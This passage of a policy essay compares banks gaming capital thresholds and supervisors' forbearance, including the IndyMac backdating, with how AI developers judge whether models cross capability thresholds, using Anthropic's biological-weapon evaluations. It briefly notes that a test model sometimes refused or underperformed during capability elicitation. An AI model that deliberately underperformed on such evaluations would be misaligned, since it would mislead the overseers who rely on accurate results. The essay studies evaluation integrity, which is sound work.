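The test can also miss manipulation that runs in both directions. McCrary gives the example of teachers who mark some failing students up and some passing students down, depending on who would benefit from summer school. If as many students are moved up as down, the distribution stays smooth. This is a smaller worry in banking, where the pressure at a capital cutoff is mostly to stay above it.

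A more serious problem is that a test may miss clustering that exists. Fitzgerald (2024) reran 45 such tests using data from 36 published studies. In over 44 percent of them, the data couldn't rule out an upward jump of 50 percent at the cutoff. Many researchers had thus treated a noisy result as evidence that there was no jump. If a study of a few hundred banks finds no clustering at 10 percent, the reason may only be that too few banks were near the cutoff to detect it.

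Orozco and Rubio (2025) tested this directly for banks in *Regulatory Capital Management to Exceed Thresholds*. They found a statistically significant jump at 10 percent, with more banks just above the line than just below. This is good evidence that banks cluster there, but a significant jump can involve few banks, and the cushions described above suggest that this one does. The result may not hold at the 8 percent line, where the consequences are harsher but examiners will usually have been reviewing a bank's loans for some time before its capital falls that low.

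There is separate evidence that banks respond to cliff edges based on size. Many US rules apply only to banks above a certain asset size, so banks benefit from staying below the line, as AI developers do with capability thresholds. *Watch What They Do*, by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, uses the bunching of banks below these thresholds to estimate what regulation costs them. In their model, a bank slightly over the threshold shrinks to get under it, while one far above accepts the regulation because shrinking would cost more. This is the same pattern as in the toy model of shading, except that the banks actually shrink.

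In *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring*, Siedlarek and Wang used data from 2016 to 2023 to study what happened after regulators removed one of these cutoffs, at $50 billion. They found that the new rules reduced the bunching just below it. As with the Pakistani tax reform, this makes it hard to attribute the bunching to round numbers or habit.

### From 9.8 to 10 percent

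Suppose a bank has $2 billion of assets with an average risk weight of 50 percent, which makes $1 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its total capital is $98 million, so its ratio is 9.8 percent. To reach 10 percent, it needs to add $2 million of capital or cut its risk-weighted assets by $20 million, to $980 million.

The bank could sell $2 million of new shares, or it could let $20 million of ordinary business loans be repaid and put the money into Treasury bonds, which have a risk weight of zero. Either would make it a little safer, but the second may leave its customers with less credit.

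The bank could also reassess its bad loans. When it expects losses, it makes a provision, a charge against profit that goes into an allowance for loan losses. A smaller provision means higher profit and more Tier 1 capital. But cutting provisions by $2 million often doesn't solve the problem, because the allowance itself counts towards total capital, up to 1.25 percent of risk-weighted assets, or $12.5 million here.

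If the allowance is $10 million, cutting it by $2 million raises Tier 1 by $2 million but leaves total capital at $98 million, because the allowance is also part of total capital. (With tax on the extra profit, total capital would fall slightly.) If the allowance is $16 million, the top $3.5 million doesn't count toward total capital, so the same cut adds the full $2 million and the bank reaches 10 percent.

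The reverse is true for write-offs. A bank with an allowance under the cap loses total capital when it writes off a loan, so it can gain by delaying the write-off another quarter. A bank with an allowance well over the cap loses no total capital until it tops the allowance up again.

Lowering the bank's average risk weight from 50 to 49 percent would also take the needed $20 million out of the denominator. Most banks use weights set by regulators, but their choices still affect the average. An unsecured loan that is more than 90 days overdue has a weight of 150 percent, compared with 100 percent for most business loans. If $40 million of loans are about to become that late, giving the borrowers more time to pay keeps $20 million out of the denominator. Extensions like this are sometimes sensible banking, and an outsider will find it hard to tell when they aren't.

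| What the bank does | Capital | Risk-weighted assets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $98m | $1,000m | 9.8% |
| Sells $2m of shares | $100m | $1,000m | 10.0% |
| Replaces $20m of loans with Treasury bonds | $98m | $980m | 10.0% |
| Cuts provisions by $2m, allowance above the cap | $100m | $1,000m | 10.0% |
| Cuts provisions by $2m, allowance below the cap | $98m | $1,000m | 9.8% |
| Lowers its average risk weight by one point | $98m | $980m | 10.0% |

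These figures ignore tax and some small knock-on changes in risk-weighted assets, so a real bank would need to do slightly more.

Orozco and Rubio found that banks often issue new equity to get over the line, and use accounting discretion mainly when the shortfall is small. This roughly matches the toy model, except that the model left out real improvement, which many banks seem to choose for larger gaps. So the 10 percent line does some of what its designers hoped for, though banks still shade their figures when they are only two-tenths of a point short.

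### Bad loans and distressed assets

Accounting discretion also matters for banks whose capital is far from a cutoff. Liberty Street Economics (2025), the New York Fed's research blog, describes a growing body of research on how banks use this discretion to get round regulation.

Huizinga and Laeven (2012), in *Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis*, compared US banks' own valuations of their real estate assets with the values implied by the stock market. During the mortgage crisis the banks' figures were higher, especially at the bigger banks. Banks with a lot of mortgage-backed securities also set aside less for bad loans. Distressed banks made their books look better by choosing how to classify these securities, because a security that a bank says it will hold to maturity can stay on the books at cost, while one that it may sell must be recorded at its market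 price.

Share prices are an imperfect measure of what mortgage assets are worth. Investors may undervalue the assets in a panic, in which case a bank that reports a higher value could be right. But in *Accounting Discretion of Banks During a Financial Crisis*, an earlier version of the study, the market's discount on these assets was smaller for distressed banks, because they benefit most from government support, which holds up their share prices. The comparison may therefore understate how much the weakest banks overvalued their assets. Together, the two versions show that banks had room to overstate asset values and that many did so in a crisis, but neither tests whether the overstatement was greatest near a capital cutoff.

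Outside examinations provide more telling evidence. Fissel and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Dahl, O'Keefe and Hanweck, which covered almost all US commercial and savings banks between 1987 and 1997. It found that on-site examinations led banks to recognise more losses on business loans. Since an examination doesn't make borrowers less able to repay, some of those losses must already have existed, although examiners can also be too pessimistic.

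A study the following year by Curry, O'Keefe and colleagues looked at formal enforcement actions from 1978 to 1998. The actions affected provisions, write-offs and dividends, which managers largely control, but had no clear effect on new outside capital or asset growth. The effects usually lasted two quarters or less. Banks can evidently change provisions more easily than capital, whether the pressure is to raise provisions or lower them.

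### When the bank builds the measuring instrument

The largest banks have had more freedom than this. Under Basel II, an international agreement in use from about 2007, a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and its risk weights were based on those estimates. This is the closest banking comes to an AI developer's position.

Mariathasan and Merrouche, in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2014), studied 115 banks in 21 OECD countries. They found that risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets once a bank had approval to use its own risk models, and fell most at banks with little capital. The fall alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because the Basel agreement was meant to reward banks that hold safer loans, and a bank that knows its loans are safe has more reason to apply for approval. The larger fall at banks with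 little capital is harder to explain without manipulation.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) checks the estimates against what borrowers later did, using records of individual loans in Germany. Banks there moved their portfolios onto the new models in stages, so loans under the models can be compared with loans still under the old rules. In an earlier version of the paper, the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safe. Their lending staff therefore seem to have known about the risk, which makes honest error a poor explanation.

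The weak economy could still explain some of the gap, since defaults rose everywhere after 2008. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), avoid this problem by studying large US loans that several banks make together. Each bank estimates the risk of the same borrower at the same time, and banks with less capital gave lower estimates. In an earlier version, they estimated that the difference in the probability of default across a whole portfolio was up to one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's Tier 1 ratio by as much as a third. That is an upper bound rather than a typical case, but our imaginary bank at 9.8 percent needed to raise its ratio by only a fiftieth.

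Something similar happens with trading risk. A bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and regulators base part of its capital requirement on that figure. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng counted how often banks lost more than the figure they had reported. Such losses became more frequent in the quarter after a bank's equity fell, especially when the whole financial system was under stress, so the figures became less reliable when banks most needed them to be accurate.

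I find these studies more convincing evidence of shading than the jump at 10 percent, because they test for bias directly by comparing a judgement with a later outcome or with someone else's judgement of the same loan. They don't show that banks were trying to clear a particular cutoff, since a lower risk weight helps a bank at any capital ratio. The equivalent for AI developers would be to have several teams test the same model, or to compare a finding with what the model later did.

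US regulators have guarded against this by making the largest banks calculate their risk-weighted assets twice, once with their own models and once with standard weights, and meet the capital requirement on the higher figure. In April 2026 Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* objected to a proposal to end the double calculation, arguing that the change would remove a safeguard against gaming.

### Is a cushion innocent?

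A bank supervisor might find much of this suspicion odd, because supervisors want banks to hold more than the minimum. According to the FDIC's examination manual, as quoted by the FDIC Office of Inspector General, most banks do so and "generally are expected to". A bank that deliberately stays at 11 percent is doing what the rule is meant to encourage.

Banks also held spare capital before the rule existed. The Chilean central bank's review cites research showing that New York banks did so before the Great Depression, to reassure depositors who might otherwise run. Juselius, Ponte Marques and Tarashev, in *Banks' regulatory risk tolerance* (2025), studied 17 large US banks and 17 in the euro area, over 34 quarters before the financial crisis and 34 after it, and found that the banks kept headroom under each successive set of rules. A bank whose profits vary from year to year needs headroom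 above any threshold it doesn't want to fall below by accident.

But this explains a cluster of banks at 11 or 13 percent much better than a jump in their number at 10. At 10.1 percent, our imaginary bank has a cushion of $1 million, which a single bad loan could wipe out, so a cautious banker wouldn't choose to stop there. The innocent explanation is therefore probably right about most banks but wrong about at least some of those just above the cutoff.

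Banks also shrink their voluntary buffers when regulators raise capital requirements. *The impact of capital requirements on bank capital* (Albertazzi, Ponte Marques and colleagues, 2025) found that banks offset about half of an increase by running down these buffers rather than raising new equity, and that banks with many bad loans did this more. A Bank of England study, *The impact of changes in bank capital requirements*, likewise found that UK banks used up existing buffers when requirements rose. This isn't dishonest, since buffers exist to be used, but raising a requirement by one percentage point may add only half a point of capital, and less at banks with many bad loans, which need it most.

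In 2011 European authorities told a group of large banks to reach a higher capital ratio within months. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, found that these banks reported more regulatory capital without a matching increase in book equity. Part of the increase came from smaller deductions, which are the amounts a bank must subtract from its book equity when calculating regulatory capital.

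What happens to a bank after it reaches a capital cutoff is a better guide to its soundness than its ratio on the day. The FDIC's inspectors followed 18 banks that had all received the worst supervisory rating, most of them under orders to reach a stated level of capital. Eight complied but later fell below the regulatory minimum. Only three of the 18 still had one of the two worst ratings at the end, so the orders did not fail, but reaching the required level did not mean that a bank's trouble was over. Similarly, Orozco and Rubio found that banks that used accounting discretion to cross the 10 percent line became less stable.

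## Whether supervisors hold the line: forbearance before 2008

A bank that adjusts its figures to look healthier still needs a supervisor to accept them. In the decades before the 2008 crisis, US supervisors often knew that a bank was in trouble but delayed acting, and sometimes they helped it report that nothing was wrong.

### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as long-term fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 of the 3,287 federally insured thrifts were insolvent if one counted only their tangible assets, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*.

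The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980, and to 3 percent in January 1982. It also loosened the definition of capital. A thrift that sold mortgages at a loss because interest rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecognised part as an asset.

The most powerful change concerned goodwill. Suppose a failed thrift owes depositors $100,000 and owns a $100,000 mortgage that is now worth only $80,000 because interest rates have risen. A healthy thrift that takes it over for nothing acquires $20,000 more in debts than in assets, and records the difference as an asset called goodwill. Under the rules from 1982, it could write off that goodwill over as long as 40 years, at $500 a year. Meanwhile it would recover the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as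 the borrower repaid the loan, typically over about ten years, which added $2,000 a year to income. Taking over an insolvent thrift therefore produced reported profits. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's capital as the Bank Board measured it.

The Bank Board had little money to do anything else. Closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the thrifts' insurance fund held only $6.3 billion. Many officials also thought the insolvencies existed only "on paper" and would disappear when interest rates fell. Rates did fall, and many thrifts returned to profit in 1983. But thrifts that were still insolvent on the tangible measure held 35 percent of the industry's assets, and they could keep growing with government-insured deposits. Many lent heavily to property developers. An owner whose stake is already gone has good reason to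 gamble, because someone else covers the losses. The cleanup eventually cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion.

The Bank Board tried to tighten its rules from late 1984, but it had earlier loosened the measure of insolvency. It could not act until a thrift was insolvent by that measure, and many hopeless thrifts still looked sound.

Supervisors also examined ordinary banks less often. The average gap between examinations grew from 379 days in 1979 to 609 days in 1986, according to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*. At the end of 1986, 1,814 commercial banks under the FDIC's supervision had gone three years without an examination. This isn't strictly forbearance, since examiners can't excuse a problem that nobody has found, but the problems kept growing.

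Congress abolished the Bank Board in 1989, and the 1991 law behind Prompt Corrective Action was meant to stop regulators from delaying. It generally required them to close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days and to examine most banks every year. But regulators still decided how much weight to give a bank's evidence, and the IndyMac case showed how much discretion that left them.

### IndyMac

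IndyMac made mortgages, often without checking what borrowers earned, and sold them to investors. When investors stopped buying in late 2007, it was left holding $10.7 billion of loans. It relied increasingly on brokered deposits, which grew from about $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion in March 2008.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had taken over thrift supervision, sometimes had as many as 40 examiners working on IndyMac, and they noticed many of its problems. Yet apart from a brief downgrade in 2001, OTS gave it an overall rating of 2, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, until early 2008. It took no enforcement action until June of that year, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009). On the figures used in that review, IndyMac's total capital ratio at the end of March 2008 was 10.26 percent, only slightly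 above the 10 percent line.

The same office reconstructed what happened next in *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009). While reviewing the first-quarter accounts, IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed several corrections. These, together with earlier corrections that IndyMac hadn't made, would have pushed the ratio for 31 March below 10 percent, so IndyMac would have needed an FDIC waiver to accept brokered deposits.

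On 9 May 2008, IndyMac's chief executive held a conference call with a partner from the bank's auditor and Darrel Dochow, the western regional director of OTS. The chief executive asked whether IndyMac could record a payment its holding company was making in May as if the money had arrived by 31 March. Dochow agreed without getting any supporting documents.

The holding company paid in $50 million that day. IndyMac recorded $18 million of it in the March quarter, the amount it needed to stay well capitalized. The holding company's board had intended the whole sum for the second quarter.

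Accounting rules let a bank count capital that its owner has promised but not yet paid, but only if the bank holds a binding note from before the quarter ended. IndyMac had no such note. The auditors had never seen a backdated contribution and told investigators that they accepted this one only because OTS had approved it. Dochow's approval overcame their objection, so they could sign off on the review that IndyMac needed for a filing due on 15 May. It also meant that the FDIC did not have to rule on a waiver.

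The FDIC didn't know this. It told ProPublica, for *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators*, that OTS had mentioned an $18 million note on 10 May, after the FDIC asked why IndyMac's filings were late. The FDIC didn't find out until after the thrift had closed that no note existed. It isn't clear that OTS set out to deceive anyone, because one of its deputy directors said he too had been told there was a note.

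OTS lowered IndyMac's rating to 5 on 20 June. Depositors withdrew $1.55 billion after a US senator published a letter about IndyMac's condition, and OTS closed it on 11 July. The FDIC put the cost to the insurance fund at $10.7 billion.

John Reich, the director of OTS, argued that the backdating had made no difference because IndyMac was already reducing its use of brokered deposits. He was probably right that IndyMac would have failed anyway. The $18 million was less than 0.2 percent of the eventual loss, and years of generous ratings did far more damage than one phone call. But the delay hurt some depositors. IndyMac would have faced limits on the interest it could offer if its capital ratio had been below 10 percent, and it was advertising some of the highest rates in the country. Its uninsured deposits grew by $91 million between the end of March and the end of June, and people who deposited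 money in those months lost most of whatever exceeded the $100,000 insurance limit. The Los Angeles Times, in *Regulator provided cover for IndyMac*, suggested that the FDIC might have arranged a sale at no cost to its fund if it had known sooner, but that would have required a willing buyer.

The backdating went further than shading, because no defensible reading of the accounts put the money in March. This was forbearance, but it looked like compliance because IndyMac's reported figures showed another bank a little above 10 percent. A researcher counting the banks that supervisors had openly excused would have missed it.

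### Five more thrifts

Investigators learned of five similar cases. They left the thrifts unnamed because all five were still operating.

| Thrift | Money arrived | Recorded in quarter ending | What OTS did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndyMac | 9 May 2008 | 31 March 2008 | Approved it beforehand |
| 1 | 5 August 2008 | 30 June 2008 | Ordered it |
| 2 | 29 July 2008 | 30 June 2008 | Objected, then let it stand |
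| 3 | 23 July 2008 | 30 June 2008 | Found out too late to require a correction |
| 4 | 11 January 2007 | 31 December 2006 | Found out afterwards and accepted it |
| 5 | 17 October and 20 November 2007 | 30 September 2007 | Found out afterwards and forced a reversal |

At Thrift 1 the idea came from the supervisor, when the senior deputy director of OTS, in Washington, told regional officials to have the holding company contribute money and date the contribution to June. According to one of those officials, the regional director warned that there was no note to support this, and the senior deputy director said he would accept that. The thrift's capital was already above 10 percent, but OTS had just told it to hold 15 percent. By February 2009 it was critically undercapitalized.

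Thrift 2's finance chief told examiners that reporting as "adequately capitalized", the second-highest category, could cause a liquidity crisis because the thrift needed brokered deposits. The regional OTS accountant said the rules didn't allow backdating. The thrift went ahead anyway, and OTS never made it correct the report.

Thrift 3's holding company put in just enough money to make it well capitalized. Nobody knew at the time that the thrift didn't need the money. It had given some home loans a risk weight of 100 percent when they qualified for 50, and with the correct weights it would have been well capitalized all along.

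Thrift 4's ratio was 10.01 percent without the extra money and 10.07 percent with it. An examiner wrote that he wasn't sure the thrift had been well capitalized, because he had found other errors he couldn't resolve. He and the regional accountant thought the thrift should reverse the entry. A field manager overruled them after talking to the holding company's lawyer and accountants.

Only Thrift 5 had to restate its accounts. Its managers argued that the holding company's intention to provide capital was an asset. OTS's chief accountant disagreed, and the auditor had to reissue its opinion.

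In several of these cases the accountants and examiners applied the rule correctly and a more senior official gave way. That fits the idea that pressure on a judge comes from responsibility for the consequences, which a staff accountant doesn't have. But six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they don't show how common backdating was. OTS had looked for cases mainly among 82 reports that thrifts had amended to show more capital, and that search would miss any backdating done before the first filing.

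### What happened when the trigger worked

After more than 300 banks had failed, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed how Prompt Corrective Action had performed. The GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) follows every bank that fell into one of the three lowest capital categories from the start of 2006 to September 2010.

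Of the 569 banks classed as undercapitalized, 270 had failed by the end of the period, each at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Forty-six had disappeared, mostly through mergers, at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered. A further 25 banks failed without ever being classed as undercapitalized.

The law's main purpose was to limit losses to the fund, but it had little visible effect on them. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets at failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1 percent at those that hadn't. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

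This comparison is somewhat biased against the law because it covers only banks that failed. It leaves out banks that raised capital in time to avoid the restrictions, which would count as successes. Regulators told GAO that banks do hold extra capital for this purpose. They also said that the 90-day deadline for closing the weakest banks gives buyers time to inspect them, leads to higher bids, and helps state officials act when they are under heavy pressure to wait.

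The regulators' main defence was that the economy collapsed faster than the rule was designed to handle. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Two-fifths of those that went through the process entered it at one of the two stages below the first.

Supervisors usually knew a bank was in trouble before it failed. GAO checked 252 failed banks and found that 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed. The typical bank on a list had been there for 631 days. In a separate set of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days, and 28 percent none until their last 90. Supervisors acted faster in later failures, where those shares fell to about 22 and 8 percent.

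### Capital is a late signal

Part of the trouble was the use of capital as the measure. A bank's capital falls only after the bank accepts that a loan won't recover and sets money aside for the loss, and a hopeful banker can delay both steps.

GAO tested whether other figures would have given earlier warning and found that overdue loans did. A typical bank had about a 2.8 percent chance of failing within a year, while a bank whose share of overdue loans was one standard deviation higher had a 7.8 percent chance. GAO also built a model that combined capital with earnings, overdue loans, easily sold assets and sources of funding. The model's average estimate of the risk of failure in early 2008 was about 20 percent for banks that later failed without ever tripping the capital trigger, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

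Peek and Rosengren's study of New England banks allows a rough test of how the 1991 triggers would have worked in an earlier crisis. Supervisors took formal enforcement action against 162 of the banks. Only 19 of these had capital below 4 percent of total assets, the level at which the compulsory restrictions start, in the quarter before the examination that led to the action. At the other 143, supervisors acted before this trigger would have forced them to. Some of those banks might have failed the law's risk-weighted tests, for which there are no figures before 1990. Even so, a supervisor who waited for the rule would usually have acted later than supervisors did at the time.

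Banks' capital dropped suddenly, in different quarters at different banks, even though the same property slump hit the whole region and should have reduced capital at roughly the same time. Peek and Rosengren concluded that many banks put off recognising their losses until examiners pressed them.

The 1991 law limited supervisors' freedom to ignore a low capital ratio, but they could still delay the moment it became low. If an examiner doesn't press a bank to recognize losses, the ratio stays above the threshold and the law requires no action. Making a consequence compulsory may therefore shift forbearance into how the ratio is measured, where it is harder to see, and IndyMac is the crudest example.

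### Which supervisors are lenient, and when

Brown and Dinç (2011) asked in *Too Many to Fail?* whether governments are slower to act against a failing bank when other banks are also weak. They followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks, governments took over or closed 40, and other financial firms bought 32.

The purchases complicate the analysis, because a weak bank that finds a buyer disappears before the government has to decide what to do with it. Brown and Dinç therefore estimated the two ways of disappearing together. For each they modelled the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a bank still operating today will go in the next short interval:

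λ(*t*) = *b*(*t*) × exp(*βx* + *μ*).

Here *b*(*t*) is a baseline that varies over time, *x* stands for measured facts such as the bank's own condition and the health of the country's other banks, *β* is the weight on each fact, and *μ* allows for unmeasured differences.

Governments were less likely to take over or close a bank when other banks were also weak. The rate of takeover or closure was 15 to 40 percent higher when the other banks were fairly healthy (at the 75th percentile) than when they were fairly weak (at the 25th). For example, a bank with a 4 percent chance per year of being taken over or closed in a weak system would have a 4.6 to 5.6 percent chance in a healthier one.

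That could be sensible, because closing many banks at once might start a panic or force asset sales at very low prices. But the pattern remained when Brown and Dinç controlled for financial crises and the risk of contagion. It was also stronger where the government had a large budget deficit, which suggests that governments sometimes wait because they can't afford to close banks. The Bank Board had the same problem in 1983.

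Comparing supervisors with one another is harder, because banks can choose who supervises them, and a weak bank may choose a lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a federal law under which state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered US banks, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so on average the two supervisors see the same bank in similar health.

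Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors were more likely to raise it again. The gap was widest in the management score, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios under federal supervision.

This shows that state and federal supervisors differ, but not which of them is right. American Banker, in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, reported that one of the state regulators' main objections was that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. That is a fair reason to look closely at the study, but the rotation makes it hard to blame the result on the choice of banks, and there is some evidence that leniency did harm. States with more lenient regulators had more bank failures,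 and the assets of their failed banks sold at bigger discounts. Within the sample, a bank whose state supervisor was unusually lenient was also more likely to get into serious trouble later. Weak local economies could explain part of this, since they cause failures and also make supervisors reluctant to act.

Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency. State supervisors went easier on banks when the local economy was doing badly, which is when a strict examination is most useful. A lack of money and trained staff also mattered. The researchers found no support for the popular theory that supervisors are lenient because they hope for jobs at the banks.

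### Why a judge waits

Closing a bank frightens depositors, takes a lender away from borrowers, and brings the supervisor immediate blame, including for not acting sooner. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) describe the supervisor as weighing these immediate consequences against the risk of wider financial distress later. They cite earlier work suggesting that supervisors also delay to hide their own past mistakes, or because they fear that bad news will set off a panic. An earlier study by Brown and Dinç found that governments were more likely to take over or close failing banks just after an election than just before one.

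An example with invented numbers shows how much such motives can distort a decision. Suppose closing a bank now would cost the insurance fund 10. If the supervisor waits, the bank either recovers at no cost or fails later at a cost of 30. Waiting saves the fund money on average only if the chance of recovery is above two-thirds.

Now suppose the supervisor feels blame worth 5 for closing the bank today and 6 if it fails later, but none if it recovers. Waiting suits the supervisor whenever

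6 × (1 − *p*) < 5,

where *p* is the chance of recovery, so whenever *p* is above one-sixth. For any chance between one-sixth and two-thirds, the supervisor waits and the fund would have been better off with a closure. The supervisor needn't be corrupt or even wrong about the odds. The gap arises because the cost of failure triples with delay while the blame barely grows.

Supervisors' dependence on the industry widens that gap. In the 1980s, thrifts owned the regional Home Loan Banks that supervised them, and their lobbyists had helped write the law on supervision. The Bank Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers, so it pursued its strongest cases and compromised on the rest. States that earned fees from the thrifts they chartered competed to offer looser rules.

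It also matters that OTS decided how to treat IndyMac while the FDIC's fund bore the loss. Ellen Seidman, a former director of OTS, told ProPublica that tension between the FDIC and the other bank regulators had "been there forever". The FDIC tends to want early action because it has a fund to protect. William Black, a former OTS lawyer, gave the Los Angeles Times a harsher explanation of how OTS handled IndyMac, saying it didn't want to lose control of the thrift to the FDIC. That is his interpretation, and the inspector general's report doesn't establish it.

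### When waiting is right

When supervisors close a bank that would have survived, its borrowers may struggle to find another lender who knows them, and its assets may sell for less than they are worth. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* warns that a "triggerhappy" approach could cause a collapse that patience would have avoided. It argues that occasional forbearance can be worthwhile where supervisors are sophisticated, but that developing countries should allow less of it, partly because their supervisors have worse information and weaker incentives to serve the public.

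The US record gives this defence some support. Thrift 3 was sound when its assets were counted correctly, so a strict supervisor would have restricted it because of an accounting error. GAO also warned that an earlier trigger would apply to more healthy banks, which might then spend heavily to avoid it.

The best example comes from the mutual savings banks of the early 1980s. Like the thrifts, they held old mortgages and were hurt by rising interest rates. Their insurer, the FDIC, also showed some forbearance by giving weak banks certificates that counted as capital. But it had the money to close the worst banks, restricted the growth of others, and relied less on accounting that made banks look healthier than they were. Some savings banks later failed after making poor investments, but their failures cost a small fraction of what the thrift failures did.

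Waiting to close the thrifts was a very bad bet. If closing them would have cost $25 billion in 1983 and waiting led to a bill of $160 billion, waiting needed at least an 84 percent chance of a full recovery to break even. That figure is too high, because the later bill included thrifts that were still solvent in 1983 or didn't yet exist, and because the calculation ignores interest. But even with the later bill halved, the break-even chance would be 69 percent.

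The undercapitalized banks that GAO followed had worse odds. By September 2010, 346 of the 569 cases were settled, and in 76 of those, or 22 percent, the bank had recovered or disappeared at little cost to the deposit insurance fund. The other 223 could have raised that share later. Still, a supervisor who assumed in those years that an undercapitalized bank would recover was usually wrong.

Forbearance seems to have worked best when the supervisor kept the bank from growing and could afford to close it if it didn't recover. Accurate accounts also matter, because without them nobody can tell whether the bank is recovering.

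IndyMac could have sought forbearance lawfully by reporting a ratio below 10 percent and applying to the FDIC for a waiver to keep taking brokered deposits. The FDIC might have granted it, perhaps with conditions, but it would have decided knowing the true figure and with its own money at risk.

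## How AI test results become a finding that a threshold is or is not crossed

IndyMac, its auditor and its supervisor were all looking at one number, and accounting rules determined what could go into it. An AI developer has no such number. Its staff collect scores from automated tests, ratings from experts and notes from people who tried to misuse the model, and then somebody at the company decides whether this evidence shows that the model has crossed a capability threshold. At least six choices in this process can change the answer. Biology is a good example because Anthropic publishes a lot about its biological tests, and its recent models have come close enough to a threshold for the choices to matter.

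### Six choices on the way to a finding

The developer first has to describe the threat. For example, Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to take a new kind of weapon from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

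That wording leaves much open to interpretation, and the footnotes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) clarify some of it. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top universities. The specialists in question might number in the hundreds. The weapon's consequences could be at least comparable to those of Covid-19, and "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But the main condition is that the model can "functionally substitute" for the specialist, and Anthropic doesn't specify how many of a specialist's failings the model may have and still count as a substitute.

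To check whether a model could help a team build a weapon, the developer uses safer tasks as stand-ins. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic used two automated tests for the CB-2 threshold. In one, the model designed RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. In the other, the model predicted how altered virus shells would behave. Anthropic also had experts plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and ran an exercise in which small teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease.

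Each task covers only part of the threat. The crop exercise tests whether a model can help people plan research in an unfamiliar field, but not whether they could carry out the plan in a laboratory. If a model does well on some tasks and badly on others, somebody has to decide which ones matter most.

The result also depends on elicitation. A model that refuses dangerous questions will look less capable than it is, so Anthropic ran much of the testing on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

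A model's score can depend as much on its budget as on how readily it helps. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, compares the resources people and the model had in the RNA test. The people could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of computer use, a graphics processor and an allowance of a million tokens (short pieces of text), which cost about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard tasks when they can use more tokens, so the reviewers would like Anthropic to show how the score changes with the budget. The reported figure is too low if the score is still rising when the budget runs out, but it probably reflects what the model can do in that setup if the score has levelled off.

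Then someone has to decide what score is worrying. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024. It said that predefined tests might miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Its current policy says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. These reasons are sound, but without that detail nobody outside Anthropic can tell beforehand what it will conclude from a given result.

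The CB-2 finding depends heavily on expert opinion. Anthropic asks experts to rate how much the model helped on a scale from 0 to 4. A 3 means the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offered the kind of rare insights that only a world-leading expert could provide. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0. If the first two each gave it a 3, the chemists' median is 3 and their average is 2, so with this few raters the result depends on which measure is used. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. The outside reviewers think fewer than ten experts may have taken part in all, which they consider too few for a finding that depends so heavily on them.

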